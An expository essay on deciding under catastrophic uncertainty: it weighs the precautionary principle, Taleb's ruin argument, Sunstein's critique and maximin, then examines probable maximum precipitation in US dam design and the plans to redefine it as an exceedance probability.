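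If a yearly risk of ruin stays constant, ruin eventually becomes almost certain, but this can take a very long time. A risk of one in 10,000 a year adds up to about 1% over a century and takes about 6,900 years to reach 50%. Taleb and colleagues recommend that we treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable", which ignores the difference between ruin this century and ruin in several thousand years. Ruin is also not inevitable if the risk falls fast enough. If the yearly chance starts at 1% and shrinks by 5% each year, the total chance of ruin never exceeds about 18%. Repeated exposure is a good reason to keep lowering a risk, but we don't have to eliminate it at once.

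They also argue that permanent destruction is an infinite harm, so any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. Like Weitzman's dismal theorem, this gives no guidance when every option carries some chance of infinite harm. They partly avoid the problem by treating some risks as having practically zero probability, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. But this relies on evidence that the probability is low, and a weak record of a new danger cannot provide equally strong evidence.

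Taleb and colleagues limit their principle to harm that is both irreversible and able to spread through a whole system. Where a heavy-tailed harm stays local, they recommend rigorous risk management. They would therefore use cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power but severely restrict genetically modified crops, which they believe can spread uncontrollably. River floods and truck bombs are local, so even on their account, a heavy tail is not a reason to skip cost-benefit analysis for dikes or security guards.

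### Precautions with dangers of their own

Cass Sunstein objected in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because all of them carry some risk. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to guide decisions only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. The town's very high dike could also create a danger by encouraging people to build more houses behind it. If the dike broke, the flood could do more damage than if the town had never built one.

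Taleb and colleagues partly agree, warning that adding an intervention to prevent ruin can create new systemic risks. They prefer to remove the activity that causes the threat. They compare relying on modified crops to prevent famine with playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. For "golden rice", a variety modified to reduce vitamin A deficiency, they suggest alternatives such as ordinary vitamin fortification. This is a good reply if the alternatives work as well as the crop. If they don't, a ban leaves people malnourished and is justified only if the crop could cause worldwide ruin, which is disputed.

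A different reply to Sunstein uses Rawls's conditions for maximin. If every option could lead to a disaster, maximin can't guarantee an acceptable minimum, so the conditions aren't met and the rule doesn't apply. This reply avoids a contradiction, but it leaves people without guidance in some of the hardest cases.

Sunstein also argues that vivid dangers lead people to neglect probability. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. People typically offered $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the risk was losing $20, they offered $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. Taleb and colleagues reply that such experiments underestimate how bad the consequences of a rare event can be, and that a strong reaction to a small probability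 is rational if the harm is large enough. That may be true of epidemics, but it doesn't explain the experiment, in which the shock was the same at both probabilities.

Ignoring a catastrophe because its probability is uncertain is also a mistake. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, argues that economists who advise governments have a duty to represent such uncertainty honestly, because leaving a catastrophe out also affects policy. He cites an analysis by Simon Dietz that included a heavy tail but capped losses at 99% of consumption. With carbon dioxide stabilized at 550 parts per million, the average damage from another tonne was $224 to $378, depending on the weight given to future and unequal consumption. A US government estimate from the same economic model was $42.90, though it used a higher discount rate. Frank's argument supports including catastrophes in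 the calculation, but doing so still requires estimating probabilities and assigning some value to civilization.

People who use a rule without probabilities must still decide which outcomes to consider. Suppose a town council member imagines a flood that overtops even the very high dike. The worst loss with that dike becomes €1,600 million, compared with €1,000 million for no dike. Under maximin, the town should now build nothing, although nobody has learned anything new about the river. Under maxmin expected utility, a flood with a chance of at most 0.1% would add only €1 million to the very high dike's worst expected loss.

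Gardiner would exclude unrealistic threats, which prevents some of these reversals. But calling a threat realistic involves a rough judgment about its probability. That judgment is easier to make than an exact estimate, and it may be enough to make a decision, but it means the rule still relies on probability.

Applying maximin to every conceivable harm can also mean giving up large benefits. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker who must choose between a dull local job and a much better one in Chicago. The plane to Chicago might crash, so someone following maximin would take the dull job. Rawls could reply that his second condition for using maximin isn't met, because the New Yorker cares a great deal about having a better job. Taleb and colleagues would add that one person's death in a crash doesn't spread to everyone else. They and Rawls would therefore reject maximin for ordinary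 risks, while Sunstein accepts a version of it that considers costs for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The practical dispute is over which dangers belong in that narrow class.

### The probable maximum storm

For more than 75 years, American engineers have designed high-hazard dams and nuclear plants around a worst case called probable maximum precipitation, or PMP. It is officially defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible over a given area and duration, at a particular place and time of year. Engineers use it to calculate the probable maximum flood, which determines how large a spillway a dam needs to release water safely.

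The idea goes back to a flood in 1913 that killed more than 600 people in Ohio, Indiana and other states. As the National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) explains, analysts start with a catalog of extreme storms and select those that could have happened over the study area. They then scale up the rainfall as if each storm had contained as much moisture as possible. If a storm dropped 400 mm of rain from air holding 50 mm of water, and the maximum for that location is 60 mm, they multiply the rainfall by 60/50 and get 480 mm. They apply further factors to adjust for moisture and mountains at the new location. In many studies, they also draw a smooth curve over the largest results to fill gaps between storm durations and areas.

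Some of the measurements are very rough. The catalog includes 560 mm of rain in 2.75 hours at D'Hanis, Texas, measured in a cattle trough, and 780 mm in 4.5 hours near Smethport, Pennsylvania, measured in a mason jar. A federal study assumed that the Smethport storm could have occurred anywhere in a region about 1,000 miles long, from northern Alabama to central New York. Several later state studies got PMP values 20% to 60% lower than the federal ones, largely because they restricted where storms like this could occur.

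The National Academies found no compelling evidence that rainfall has an upper limit, and real storms have exceeded past estimates of probable maximum precipitation (PMP). The moisture adjustment used in PMP estimates assumes that rain increases in direct proportion to moisture. Recent research suggests that one-hour extremes increase by 1.5 to 2 times as much, because additional moisture can strengthen the storm. The usual calculation may therefore underestimate short, intense storms. Such storms matter most for small drainage areas, and half of the high-hazard dams in the United States have drainage areas below 20 km².

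Calling the result a maximum obscures the fact that it can be exceeded. Rough estimates of the chance of that happening in a given year range from one in 10,000 to one in 10 million. For Whittier Narrows Dam in California alone, the average estimate is about one in 21,000, with an uncertainty range of nearly three orders of magnitude.

Two dams can meet the same "maximum" standard even though one is a thousand times as likely as the other to face a larger storm. This matters because the United States has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of facing such a storm in a given year, about two a year would be at risk of catastrophic failure, which the National Academies think society would probably not accept. If the chance were one in 10 million, the average would be about one dam every 600 years.

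PMP's defenders can reply that nobody can reliably estimate a one-in-a-million-year storm from a century of measurements. A 1994 review recognized PMP's flaws but recommended against immediate widespread changes, partly because no method was clearly better. A common standard has also helped engineers build dams with a generally excellent safety record. These are good reasons to keep a large safety margin, but they don't justify calling a PMP estimate a physical limit.

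### From a maximum to a probability

The 2024 report recommends that agencies redefine probable maximum precipitation as a rainfall depth with "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" in a specified climate period. It leaves federal and state agencies to choose the probability, because the choice depends on how much risk society will accept. The appropriate figure can vary with the dam and the number of people living downstream. Several agencies, including the Bureau of Reclamation and the Army Corps of Engineers, had already begun weighing the probability of a dam's failure against its consequences.

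In the short term, a National Academies committee recommends better storm data, more use of radar and an adjustment for warming. In the longer term, it wants computer models that simulate the atmosphere in enough detail to reproduce individual storms. Running these models many times could produce many more examples of extreme storms than the historical record contains, and the committee expects useful results within about ten years. The models would replace many subjective decisions, but their results would still depend on how well they represent clouds and turbulence, so the committee recommends a project to test them before agencies rely on them.

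The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather and ocean agency, is leading the update. Laws passed in 2021 and 2022 direct it to modernize the estimates, according to its *Modernizing PMP DRAFT Partnership Engagement Strategy* (2025). The law, as published on FindLaw, calls for a plan to update them within six years of the report, by 2030, and at least every ten years after that.

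NOAA has begun by compiling storm data. Its *Learning from the past* announces the first version of a library of historic extreme storms and notes that the probable maximum precipitation estimates in use are still decades old. Mahoney (2026), in *Project Updates*, reports that NOAA held an online workshop on the project in August 2026.

### Cheap plans and expensive walls

Planning for the worst case is easier to justify than building for it. Suppose the town builds the moderate dike and can also prepare an evacuation plan for €1 million. If the plan would save 100 lives in an extreme flood, and each life is valued at €7 million, it is worthwhile when the chance of such a flood over 50 years is above about 0.14%. The hydrologists' estimates range from 0.2% to 5%, so the plan is worthwhile even if they disagree on the figure. Replacing the moderate dike with the very high one would cost another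 €550 million, which is worthwhile only if the chance is above 55%.

Maxmin expected utility therefore supports the evacuation plan but not the very high dike. The same reasoning supports worst-case flood maps like those proposed for the Ahr, as well as stress tests, in which a bank or hospital checks whether it could cope with a severe scenario. Failing to imagine a disaster also does less harm here, because planners can rehearse several disasters and add another later, whereas a dike's builders must settle on one height. These measures become expensive if officials order repeated evacuations or require a bank to hold enough capital for every scenario.

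Expensive construction needs a stronger argument. Maximin can support it under Gardiner's conditions, for example if a slightly larger spillway on a new dam would prevent a realistic flood from destroying the city below. Minimax regret can also support it, but only if the extra cost is small enough compared with the damage it might prevent. The ruin argument supports restricting activities that could cause irreversible worldwide harm, so it doesn't justify a higher dike for one town or government protection for every building.
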